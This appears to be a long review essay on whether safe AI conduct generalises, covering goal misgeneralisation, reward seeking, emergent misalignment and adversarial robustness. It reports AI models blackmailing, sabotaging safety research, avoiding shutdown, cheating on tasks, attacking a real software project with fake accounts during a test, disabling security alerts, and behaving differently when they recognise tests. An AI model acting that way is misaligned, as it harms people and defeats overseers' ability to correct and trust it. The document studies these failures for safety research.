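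Langosco and colleagues also tried to find out what the agent had learned instead. When they let it pass through the wall at the end of the level, it kept going right in all 114 cases. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and adding a coin did not noticeably change them. So the critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin.

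Another agent earned reward by opening chests, which required keys. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The agent learned to pursue keys as if they were the goal. When the team reversed the proportions, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless.

To distinguish a wrong goal from plain incompetence, the team compared two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$. Let $p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)$ be the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some goal, and $p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$ its probability if the agent follows an arbitrary rule without one. They call a failure goal misgeneralisation if reward is low and, on average,

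$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau).$$

In a small grid world, one agent walked reliably to where its target had been during training. Its path was about 8 million times as likely if the agent was competently pursuing the wrong goal as if it was confused. For another agent, which got stuck, confusion was the better explanation. Comparing these likelihoods quickly becomes intractable in more complex settings, so nobody can apply the method to a language model. But the distinction matters, because a competent agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than a confused one.

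The problem was easy to fix once the team knew about it. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels helped a great deal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. A maze agent was harder to correct, and kept heading for the usual corner until the region where its reward could appear was quite large. All these remedies require the developer to have already realised that position might matter.

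### The pessimistic argument

In a video game, the wrong goal costs a few points. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that in a system much more intelligent than people, it would be fatal. The philosopher Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, sets out their argument roughly as follows:

1. Current methods produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to lead to highly rewarded behaviour in training.
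2. What such an AI would want most is a world with almost nothing in it that people value.
3. A superintelligent AI could take over the world and get what it wants most.
4. So if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with current methods, the result will be a world that is almost worthless to people.

Yudkowsky and Soares often compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had many descendants, but people mostly want things like food and love, which used to go along with having descendants. Once contraception was available, many people chose to have fewer children.

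A 2024 report, *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training*, argues that the danger starts before superintelligence, with AIs that can do science on the scale of curing cancer. Nobody can list the steps of such a project in advance, so developers have to specify the outcome and let the AI find the steps. To get past unforeseen obstacles, the AI must be good at choosing whatever actions lead to that outcome. It must also learn new facts and skills as it works, so it will end up with abilities it didn't have in training. Training selects only for outward behaviour, which many different goals could produce. The AI would also have many chances to take irreversible actions over years of work, and overseers are unlikely to catch them all.

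The report defines a goal about outcomes by a condition on probabilities. If $G$ means that the AI achieves its goal, $s$ is the future state of the world and $a$ is the series of actions that led there, then

$$P(G\mid s,a)=P(G\mid s).$$

If a goal depends only on the final state, how the AI got there makes no difference. An AI with no other kind of goal would avoid lying only when lies were likely to backfire. A rule such as "don't lie" is different because it depends directly on the action $a$.

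Neither part of the argument shows that good conduct can't generalise. The 2024 report states that a powerful AI with the right goals is possible, but unlikely with current methods. The argument's weakest step is probably the inference that an AI will have an unintended goal because many goals fit its behaviour. Whether it will depends on the inductive bias of training.

### Do safe motives have to be exactly right?

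Carlsmith agrees that the motives of current AIs may be quite strange, but doubts that this makes them unsafe. Small errors in an AI's values could be disastrous if people handed it the future and let it optimise without correction, but he argues that developers don't need to build such an AI. They need one that follows instructions and obeys rules against actions such as lying or seizing power. An AI could have odd reasons for obeying those rules and still be safe, just as an image classifier can be useful even though it is fooled by adversarial examples that don't fool people.

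Carlsmith also questions the first premise. Language models learn from human text what honesty and harm are before developers train them to behave well, so training can target those ideas directly. Evolution couldn't shape our ancestors to pursue genetic fitness in this way, because they had no concept of it. He also argues that anyone who treats strange behaviour in new situations as evidence that alignment is hard must treat good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easier.

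This lowers the standard from correct values to safe conduct on inputs that actually occur. But some of those inputs are dangerous. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, uses that term for inputs that give the AI a real chance of succeeding at rogue behaviour. Developers can't safely let a powerful AI practise with real chances to escape, so they have to train it on safe inputs and hope that its refusals carry over. He admits that strange motives make this harder to predict, and that an AI which also cares about outcomes may look for a harmful plan that its rules don't quite forbid. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such refusals in AIs smarter than people.

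How worrying this is depends partly on whether developers get more than one attempt. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his job in AI safety because he thinks current strategies will be enough. He argues that models improve gradually, so developers can fail many times and learn from it. Those lessons help only if failures in weak models resemble later ones. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thinks most current models are pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones (*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub, 2025).

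### Simple rules and well-chosen data

Pessimists sometimes argue that an AI would have a safe goal only by luck, because a huge number of goals would produce good behaviour in training and only a few of them are safe. Some researchers reject this argument even though they also think that advanced AI may well kill everyone. They point out that training doesn't pick at random from the rules that fit the data, but strongly favours simple ones. On this view, the difficulty is that developers don't know which data would make the intended conduct the simplest rule that fits, not that generalisation is chaotic.

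In the CoinRun experiments, Langosco and colleagues repeated the training from different random starting points and got agents that behaved the same way, presumably because "go right" is easier to learn than "find the coin". A small change in the training data then changed the goal the agents learned.

However, training that favours simple rules doesn't necessarily favour kind ones, and a rule that is simple for a network may look bizarre to a person. Developers also can't read all of the training data, and as AI systems write more of it, people will find it harder to judge what conduct it implies. This reply therefore changes the diagnosis more than it reduces the risk, though it does suggest experiments that change the data and measure the effect on conduct in other situations.

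### When training rewards the wrong conduct

Training examples may also reward the wrong conduct. Human raters may prefer answers that flatter them, and an automated grader may accept a program that passes its checks without doing the job. If a grader makes such a mistake on one task in a hundred, a model that always does what the user wants gets full marks on 99% of tasks, while a model that does whatever the grader accepts gets full marks on all of them. Training therefore favours the second model even on the training distribution.

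Competence has less of this problem. If a model makes a mistake in a program, the program crashes, and a capable model detects the mistake and fixes it. A learned habit of flattering people produces no such error, and even if the model detects the habit, whether it tries to change depends on the goals it already has. This is a good reason to expect competence to carry over further than good conduct. The reason is weaker where users complain and developers retrain the model, and weaker still if the model's goals already favor honesty enough for it to correct its own lapses.

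In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether reinforcement learning teaches models to please the grader. What the grader rewards and what users want usually coincide, so *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* separates them, using the same idea as moving the coin. The team took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from several stages of a training run, taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, and observed which it did. Later versions did what the grader wanted more often. The run included no safety training, so the result shows what this kind of training does by itself, not how OpenAI's released models behave.

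The standard remedy is more varied training, but this may also encourage systems to seek reward for its own sake. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) proposes a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of compute, more variety favours strategies that work in every environment, including reward seeking.

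Suppose that developers have 10,000 practice tasks. If they spread these evenly over 10 environments, a trick that works in only one environment can be reinforced on 1,000 tasks. If they use 1,000 environments, it can be reinforced on only 10. A habit of working out what the grader checks can be reinforced on all 10,000 in both cases. So variety is good at removing substitutes like "go right", which fail as soon as the coin moves, but it doesn't remove a substitute that earns reward in every environment. A real wish to help the user would also earn reward almost everywhere, so which of the two the system learns may depend on the few tasks where the grader is wrong.

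### Narrow lessons with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user, then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, it gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

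In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for flawed code for a class on computer security. The assistant wrote the same code, but the bad conduct hardly spread, so the code itself wasn't the cause. The original model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant would secretly write such code.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues got a stronger effect a few months later, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. After training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about sports, models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Even a model with half a billion parameters was affected. In follow-up work, they found it hard to teach a model to give bad advice only about medicine, and had to add a penalty for changes in its behaviour on other subjects. These networks apparently learned "be a bad assistant" more easily than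 "be a bad assistant about medicine", as one would expect if training favours simple rules.

Developers don't usually train models on harmful answers deliberately, but they may reward cheating by accident. In a November 2025 study at Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where those methods worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project in 12% of trials. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks, it cheated just as much, but its other bad conduct fell by at least three quarters.

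These alarming results also suggest a remedy. If a model generalises from what an action implies about its character, training it on good conduct in one narrow area might improve its conduct in many others. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that a few hundred examples of good answers were enough to restore good conduct in a misaligned model.

### Teaching reasons instead of reactions

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on older versions of Anthropic's model Claude. In the tests, the model works as an agent in a fictional company and can reach its goal, or avoid being shut down, by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a colleague for a crime. The researchers think Claude 4 did such things because nearly all its safety training was ordinary chat without tools, so in an unfamiliar role it fell back on acting like an AI in a dramatic story,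 as suggested by the text it had learned from. It behaved worse in tests where the AI had a name other than Claude.

They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of example and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over the three tests:

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
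| The same, with the assistant reasoning about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, but more of it | 85 million | 1% |
| Advising a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% or less |

The second row is the most surprising. Every example showed an assistant refusing almost the same temptation that the tests present, yet training on these examples barely helped. Adding the assistant's reasons helped much more. In the last row, a user asks for help with a hard decision and the assistant gives thoughtful advice, without facing a dilemma itself or using any tools. Training on these conversations worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about test-like cases.

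The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the team skipped the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, close to where it had started, so the subject of the examples can't explain the improvement.

The team also ran an automated audit covering many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on test-like dilemmas did not improve the audit results, even when it nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the tests. The model trained on advice got the best overall score. Among released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a similar pattern. Anthropic had trained it on artificial dilemmas, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

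Training on texts that don't show the model's own behavior can also help. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety exercises also helped a little, although the tools were of no use there.

This is the best evidence so far that developers can teach good conduct that carries over to quite different situations, but it has limits. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized models. The improvements lasted through further reinforcement learning, but that training used exercises in avoiding harm, and the researchers don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where training rewards cheating. Anthropic likewise says that its study of AI agents that design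 such training, *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, didn't test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

Later results at Anthropic have been less encouraging. In December, seven months after the study by Kutasov and colleagues, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings are consistent, since the May study also found that most of the obvious methods had narrow effects. But Lindsey's assessment suggests that the methods that succeeded in May still can't be relied on.

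### Conduct in a situation that nobody planned

Most of this evidence comes from scenarios that researchers wrote, but in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute accidentally got evidence from a real incident. During a test of hacking skills, with internet access on and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. According to the institute, nobody was harmed.

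The institute then replayed the scenario many times and described the results in its October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often, which counts against the explanation that it had thought the target was part of the exercise. When the institute asked the model separately about such an attack, it often said the attack would be harmful.

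So the model could apply the concept of harm to this situation, but the concept didn't determine its actions. This weakens the hope that models will behave well because they learned human concepts from text. It also closely resembles CoinRun, where the agent's skill carried over but its goal did not. However, this was one scenario, in a test that called for hacking and had some protections removed, so it gives little evidence of how often such things happen in ordinary use.

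Less dramatic failures do occur in ordinary work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a user who told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include a monitoring system's notifications and disabled security alerts. It was following the user's instruction, but applied it to a case the user almost certainly hadn't thought of.

### Models that recognise tests

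Newer Claude models attacked less often when the institute replayed the July scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The replay therefore can't show whether their better conduct would carry over to real projects or depends on their believing that someone is watching.

Test results can be almost worthless as an estimate of conduct in use if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose that a model recognises 90% of tests. It misbehaves in 0.1% of the situations it recognises as tests and in 5% of those it takes to be real. It will then misbehave in about 0.6% of tests, but in close to 5% of real situations if it rarely suspects that they are tests. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 0.6% figure more precise without bringing it closer to the real rate. "This is a test" becomes a feature like the red pixel, present in nearly all tests but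 rarely in use.

Tests can also understate how well models behave in real use. OpenAI studied models that often reason about the test itself, which it calls metagaming, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The company had expected the opposite, and thinks the explanation lies partly in what a model believes the test is for. For instance, a model that takes a warning for an artificial obstacle might assume it is supposed to get past it. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests helped somewhat in ranking models, even though the rates they measured did not match those in real use.

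A model may recognise a test without writing this down, so researchers can't measure test awareness just by counting how often it mentions being tested. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritises reading models' internal activations, but the probes that do this can themselves fail on unfamiliar data.

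OpenAI's main alternative to invented scenarios is to test models on conversations from actual use. It removes identifying details and has a new model continue from the same point, while another model simulates the responses of any tools. This avoids the invented companies and convenient temptations that make many tests recognizable. But the simulated responses are sometimes inconsistent, and more capable models are better at detecting this, so newer models may recognize a test as artificial even if earlier ones didn't.

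## What evidence would tell impossibility from difficulty?

One verified robust system would refute the claim that robust systems can't exist, but failed defences can't prove the claim, however many there are, because the next attempt might succeed. Most of the evidence so far consists of failures, so it matters how strongly a failure supports the claim.

### How much a failed defence proves

One security researcher, Carlini, demonstrated many of the failures. In *yet another broken defense*, he counts more than 30 published defences that he has broken. In a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he said that researchers had written over 9,000 papers on adversarial examples in ten years and made very limited progress.

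If each of those papers had been an independent attempt with a 1% chance of success, the chance of 9,000 failures would be less than 1 in $10^{39}$. But many of the papers didn't propose a defence, and many of the defences were variations on a few ideas. Some also failed for reasons unrelated to any deep limit. In the talk, Carlini took a defence from a leading security conference and changed one character in its authors' test code. The system had classified 92% of unaltered images correctly, but it classified only 5% correctly under the corrected attack. This shows that the authors tested badly, but it doesn't show whether a good defence exists.

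Failures are stronger evidence of impossibility when competent people try several different methods and all get stuck at the same level. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 looked a bit like this for a while. Progress was steady up to 2020, and extending it in a straight line would have put the record at about 90% by the time of Carlini's talk. That forecast was far too optimistic because progress slowed. The record has still risen by about nine points since 2020, so progress hasn't stopped.

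### What would settle each claim

Confirming that no robust system exists would require a theorem and a measurement showing that real data meet its conditions. For images, the theorems exist, but the measurements so far suggest that the conditions fail. A single system proven robust on every input the claim covers would refute the impossibility claim. The claim must also specify how useful the system has to be, because otherwise a program that refuses every input would refute it.

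Training data alone provably don't single out a robust system for inputs that had probability zero in training. It is still unknown whether the inductive biases of real training methods make up for this. One could train a hundred networks that differ only in their random starting weights and compare them on a type of input missing from the training data. If they disagree, the data and the bias together don't determine the behaviour. If they agree and are right on many missing types, the theorem matters little in practice. They might also agree and be wrong, like the CoinRun agents that all ran to the right even when the coin was elsewhere.

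A proof that a natural task is computationally hard would confirm that no feasible training finds a robust system. Degwekar and colleagues would be surprised by such a proof for ordinary images. It would be weaker evidence if engineers built a robust system largely by hand and no training method came close to matching it. A single training run that produced a robust system would refute the claim that training cannot find one.

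The claim that nobody can verify a robust system is harder to confirm, because it covers methods nobody has invented yet. It would become more plausible if the largest network engineers can verify stayed small even as computers and proof methods improved. A certificate of robustness for a system in everyday use, covering all the inputs that matter, would refute it.

Verification also affects the other three claims, since an unverified system can't refute any of them with certainty. After his talk, Carlini said text might be easier to defend than images, because an attacker has far fewer choices in a prompt than in a million pixel values. But he can find out in two days whether an image defence works, and he doubted anyone could do this for a language model. Someone could therefore build a robust language model without anyone being able to tell that it was robust.

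### What each side should expect to see

Proofs on either side may be a long way off, so for now people have to judge from trends.

| Observation | If robustness is impossible | If it is only hard | Present reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where robust accuracy levels off as training grows | At the same level for every method, below people | New methods raise the level | The 2024 method should level off near 90%, about where people did in a small study |
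| Cost of breaking the best safeguards, by model generation | Stops rising despite more investment | Keeps rising | Up from minutes to hours, but automated attacks may reverse this |
| Attacks that the defenders didn't foresee | Work as easily after each repair | Become rarer and more expensive | Still work against image networks, Go programs and language models |
| Regions that certificates cover | Stay too small to matter | Grow to cover realistic changes | Growing, but each covers only a small neighbourhood of one input |
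| Whether real data meet a theorem's conditions | They do | They don't | Apparently not for images, which are localised; unclear for text |
| Conduct in audits hidden from the developers | Doesn't improve along with known tests | Improves along with known tests | Mixed, and models often recognise audits |

If a single method stops improving, that is weak evidence of impossibility, because progress can come from an unexpected direction. In his talk slides, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini called certified robustness on ImageNet the result that surprised him most. One diffusion model, an image generator not built for security, had just outperformed the networks produced by six years of work on robustness, which a curve fitted to those networks' results could not have predicted.

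Repeated attacks are more informative, if researchers measure how the effort needed to succeed changes from round to round. In *The Adversarial Mind*, a Cognitive Revolution interview, the host describes an experiment on a detector that monitors a language model's internal activations. Researchers trained the detector, beat it with a new attack, and retrained it on that attack. After 70 rounds of this, the attacks still worked. Carlini, the guest, is not surprised. He recalls older work on image classifiers, in which researchers blocked each successful direction of attack and still found dozens more.

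Carlini added that the later directions were a little less effective than the earlier ones, which weakens what would otherwise look like support for impossibility. Suppose each repair makes the next attack take 5% more effort. The effort will have risen about thirtyfold after 70 rounds and about 17,000-fold after 200. If the effort doesn't rise at all, no number of repairs will help. Both sides therefore predict that the attack in round 70 will succeed, but they disagree about how much effort it will take.

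### People as an existence proof

Before anyone had a program that could recognise objects, researchers believed one was possible because people can do so. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, apply the same reasoning to robustness. If the human brain resists a type of adversarial example, a mechanism for resisting it exists, and engineers can hope to build one. If the brain doesn't, they suggest researchers should perhaps aim for systems that stay secure even though some of their parts can be fooled.

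They tested this on 38 people. They first gave each of ten image networks an added stage that blurred images roughly as the eye does, then altered photos to fool all ten networks at once. Each photo appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns, and the participant then chose between two answers, such as cat and dog. As a control, they added the same alteration upside down, which makes the photo just as noisy but barely affects the networks.

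People made more mistakes on the altered photos than on the controls. With cats and dogs, 29 of 35 participants did worse on the altered photos than on the originals, and 22 did worse on them than on the controls. In another test neither answer was right. For example, people saw a photo of an aeroplane and had to choose between cat and dog. The alteration still made people more likely to give the answer the team had chosen.

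Without a time limit, people generally weren't fooled, although the evidence for this is informal. Elsayed and colleagues invite readers to look at the pictures, and surveyed 13 participants by email about one picture of a spider that many had taken for a snake. They suggest that the brain's feedback connections, which need time to work, may make people robust. Alternatively, they suggest, people may be just as vulnerable, but to different alterations, which an attack designed for image networks doesn't find. Nobody can calculate exactly how each pixel affects a brain's answer, as an attacker can for a network.

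Later work gives some support to the second explanation. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used adversarially trained networks to design the alterations. They showed each image for a fifth of a second to people recruited online, 119 in all, who chose among nine kinds of animal. Each altered image was a total distance of at most 30 from the original, whereas two random ImageNet photos are about 130 apart. People could still recognise the animal after random noise of that size or alterations designed with an ordinary network.

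When a robust network guided the alterations, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. Guessing among nine options would be wrong 89% of the time, so people could practically no longer recognize the original. When the team aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance, so the alterations did more than degrade the images. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so a little more time doesn't seem to protect people. People were still more robust than the networks, and needed alterations about twice as large for the same effect.

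These alterations are larger than they sound. A distance of 30, spread evenly over the image's 150,528 values, changes each by about 20/255, two and a half times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. It is also debatable whether the participants made a mistake, as with the invalid CIFAR-10 images. Either way, their results don't show that a classifier can always recover the original label within this distance, but they do suggest that much smaller changes needn't fool a classifier. Today's networks still fail on many of those smaller changes.

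People are also a poor guide to what a system can learn from data alone. Evolution shaped the human visual system, so each person is born with biases that suit the physical world. Human robustness is therefore evidence against the claim that no robust system exists, but it doesn't refute the claim that training data don't single out a robust system. Still, people seem to learn to recognise letters and cars robustly, though evolution couldn't have prepared them for either. The inherited biases must be fairly general, which gives some hope that engineers could build in similar ones.

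For language models the comparison is weaker still, since skilled fraudsters can talk people into many things. Organisations cope by not relying on one person's judgement. In the interview, Carlini gives the example of companies requiring a second programmer to approve each code change. His median prediction was that models would stay about as vulnerable as they were then, and that engineers would have to build systems that tolerate the models' mistakes. For example, a program that stops an AI agent from typing into password boxes works even if an attacker has completely fooled the agent.

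### Why ciphers became dependable

Cryptography is the most encouraging precedent for a field whose defences attackers kept breaking. As Carlini explains in the interview, cryptographers spent decades proposing ciphers, breaking them and repairing the weaknesses. They can prove that particular known attacks on AES, the standard cipher for keeping data secret, will fail, but not that every attack will. According to Carlini's slides, AES was "basically perfect" within six years, whereas after more than six years of work on adversarial examples, undergraduates could still break newly published defences.

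Cryptographers and machine learning researchers have very different standards for a successful defence. In *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini (2019) credits this comparison to the computer scientist David Evans. Cryptographers aim to limit attacks to a success rate of $2^{-128}$ and call a cipher broken if an attacker reaches $2^{-127}$. Machine learning researchers aim for about $2^{-1}$, or half, and call a defence broken when attacks always succeed.

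If each guess has a $2^{-128}$ chance of success, an attacker who made a billion guesses a second for the age of the universe would have about one chance in a trillion of succeeding. Against a classifier with 70% robust accuracy, an attacker who tries four images succeeds at least once 76% of the time, if the attempts are independent. Carlini concluded that the field resembled cryptography before the 1940s, when the mathematician Claude Shannon gave cryptography a precise definition of secrecy.

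Cipher designers also have an easier job. A cipher only has to scramble data reversibly, so its designers can add as many rounds as they like, though each round slows the cipher. A language model has to be useful, and many changes that would make it safer also make it less useful. Carlini thinks repeated attack and repair might work for machine learning too, but he expects it to be harder for this reason.

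Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. The company's model found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The attack reduced the work needed to break the smallest version of HAWK from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*.

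AES held up much better. The model sped up the best known attack on a weakened version, which has 7 of the usual 10 rounds, by a factor of 200 to 800. But that attack is still impractical because it requires the victim to encrypt $2^{105}$ messages of the attacker's choice, and the full cipher remains unbroken.

On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, but they say that the newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, don't share these weaknesses. The affected systems are probably public-key ones, which let strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret. MeriTalk reports in *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* that the US National Security Agency advised agencies that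 week to list their public-key algorithms and digital signatures. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thezvi reports that Google and Mozilla also announced a move away from P-256, a widely used public-key standard.

If that reading is right, the weaknesses are in systems proven secure on the assumption that one particular problem is hard to solve, and that assumption may have been wrong. AES, which has no such proof, survived. The same caution applies to robustness theorems that assume sparse rules or a known gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, since their guarantees hold only if those assumptions do.

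The comparison with cryptography therefore still holds, but less strongly. Ciphers became dependable against the attackers of their time, and a long record of failed attacks is weaker evidence of security once much better attackers arrive. An AI system might break in a weekend a safeguard that human experts couldn't break in a year. But better attackers also speed up the cycle of attack and repair. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thinks that in the best case AI attacks will give people real confidence in the ciphers that survive. The same could happen with AI safeguards if developers replace weak ones as readily as HAWK's designers did.

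### What testing can't show

Suppose that a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{3000}$. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{3000}=0.05,\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{3000}=0.1\%.$$

A failure rate of one in a thousand would mean about a million expected failures in a billion uses. To be 95% confident of at most one expected failure in a billion uses, testers would need about three billion tests in a row without a failure.

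The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If testers write 30 scenarios and reword each one a hundred times, a model that handles one version of a scenario will probably handle the others. In the worst case, the 3,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 30 independent ones, and the limit on the failure rate rises to about 10%.

Above all, the limit applies only to the distribution that the tests came from. If 1% of real uses are of a type that the tests left out, the system could fail on all of them, raising the possible number of failures in a billion uses from one million to about eleven million. More tests from the same source would reduce only the original one million.

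Attackers make random testing even less informative. Suppose that one in 10,000 possible attacks works. A random sample of 3,000 has a 74% chance of missing every successful attack, but an attacker who tries 30,000 has a 95% chance of finding at least one. Carlini therefore recommends testing with an adversary even when the concern is accidental failure. If someone who is trying hard can't make the system fail, an accident probably won't either. This argument is good only if the tester searches at least as well as anyone the system will meet, and HAWK's reviewers did not search that well.

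### Experiments that could run now

Attack costs are hard to compare over time because attackers improve along with safeguards. To control for this, an independent team could attack three generations of a developer's models at once, with the same tools, budgets and forbidden requests, and without telling the developer its methods in advance. It would repeat the test every year with the latest tools. Optimists should become more pessimistic if each new generation costs no more to break than the previous one, even though the developer spent far more on defending it. Pessimists should reconsider if the cost rises faster than the tools improve, especially if one generation survives a budget larger than any criminal group could afford.

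**Researchers could test people and networks on images with a known right answer.** Elsayed and colleagues point out that studies of people without a time limit need a better source of truth than asking people what they see. Computer-generated scenes would provide one, because the attacker could change the lighting, the camera angle and the background but not the object. Several hundred people would then classify the images with unlimited time, and could answer that they can't tell. That would be a much firmer test than the small study by Bartoldson and colleagues. If people do no better than the networks, much of the remaining failure comes from the images. If people are nearly always right, while networks of very different designs all level off well below them, the claim that feasible training can't find a robust system becomes more plausible. A network that matched people's high accuracy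 would be strong evidence against that claim, at least for these changes.

An outside group could write tests of conduct that the developer never sees, and mix them into ordinary work so that models find them harder to recognise. The group would also secretly train a few copies of the model to misbehave in rare situations, then check whether its audits catch them. If the audits miss most of these copies, a good result for the real model is very weak evidence that it is robust, and the case that verification is impossible becomes somewhat stronger. If the audits catch nearly all of them, the real model's results become informative. Good conduct on types of dilemma that the developer never trained on should then make pessimists more optimistic, and good conduct only on familiar types should make optimists less so.

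One test is to track the size of the largest network that anyone can verify. In 2017, Katz and colleagues verified aircraft networks with 300 units. Researchers could choose a fixed set of tasks with exact safety rules, such as avoiding collisions or limiting what an agent may do to a file system. Each year they would find the largest network they can prove safe on every permitted input within a fixed budget, and measure how much worse it performs than the best unverified network. If the verified networks grow by several orders of magnitude and nearly catch up in performance, then for tasks of this kind it will be hard to defend the claim that nobody can verify a useful system. If they stay small for years while computing gets cheaper, engineers should stop relying on proofs for large networks and work on simpler monitors that they can check.
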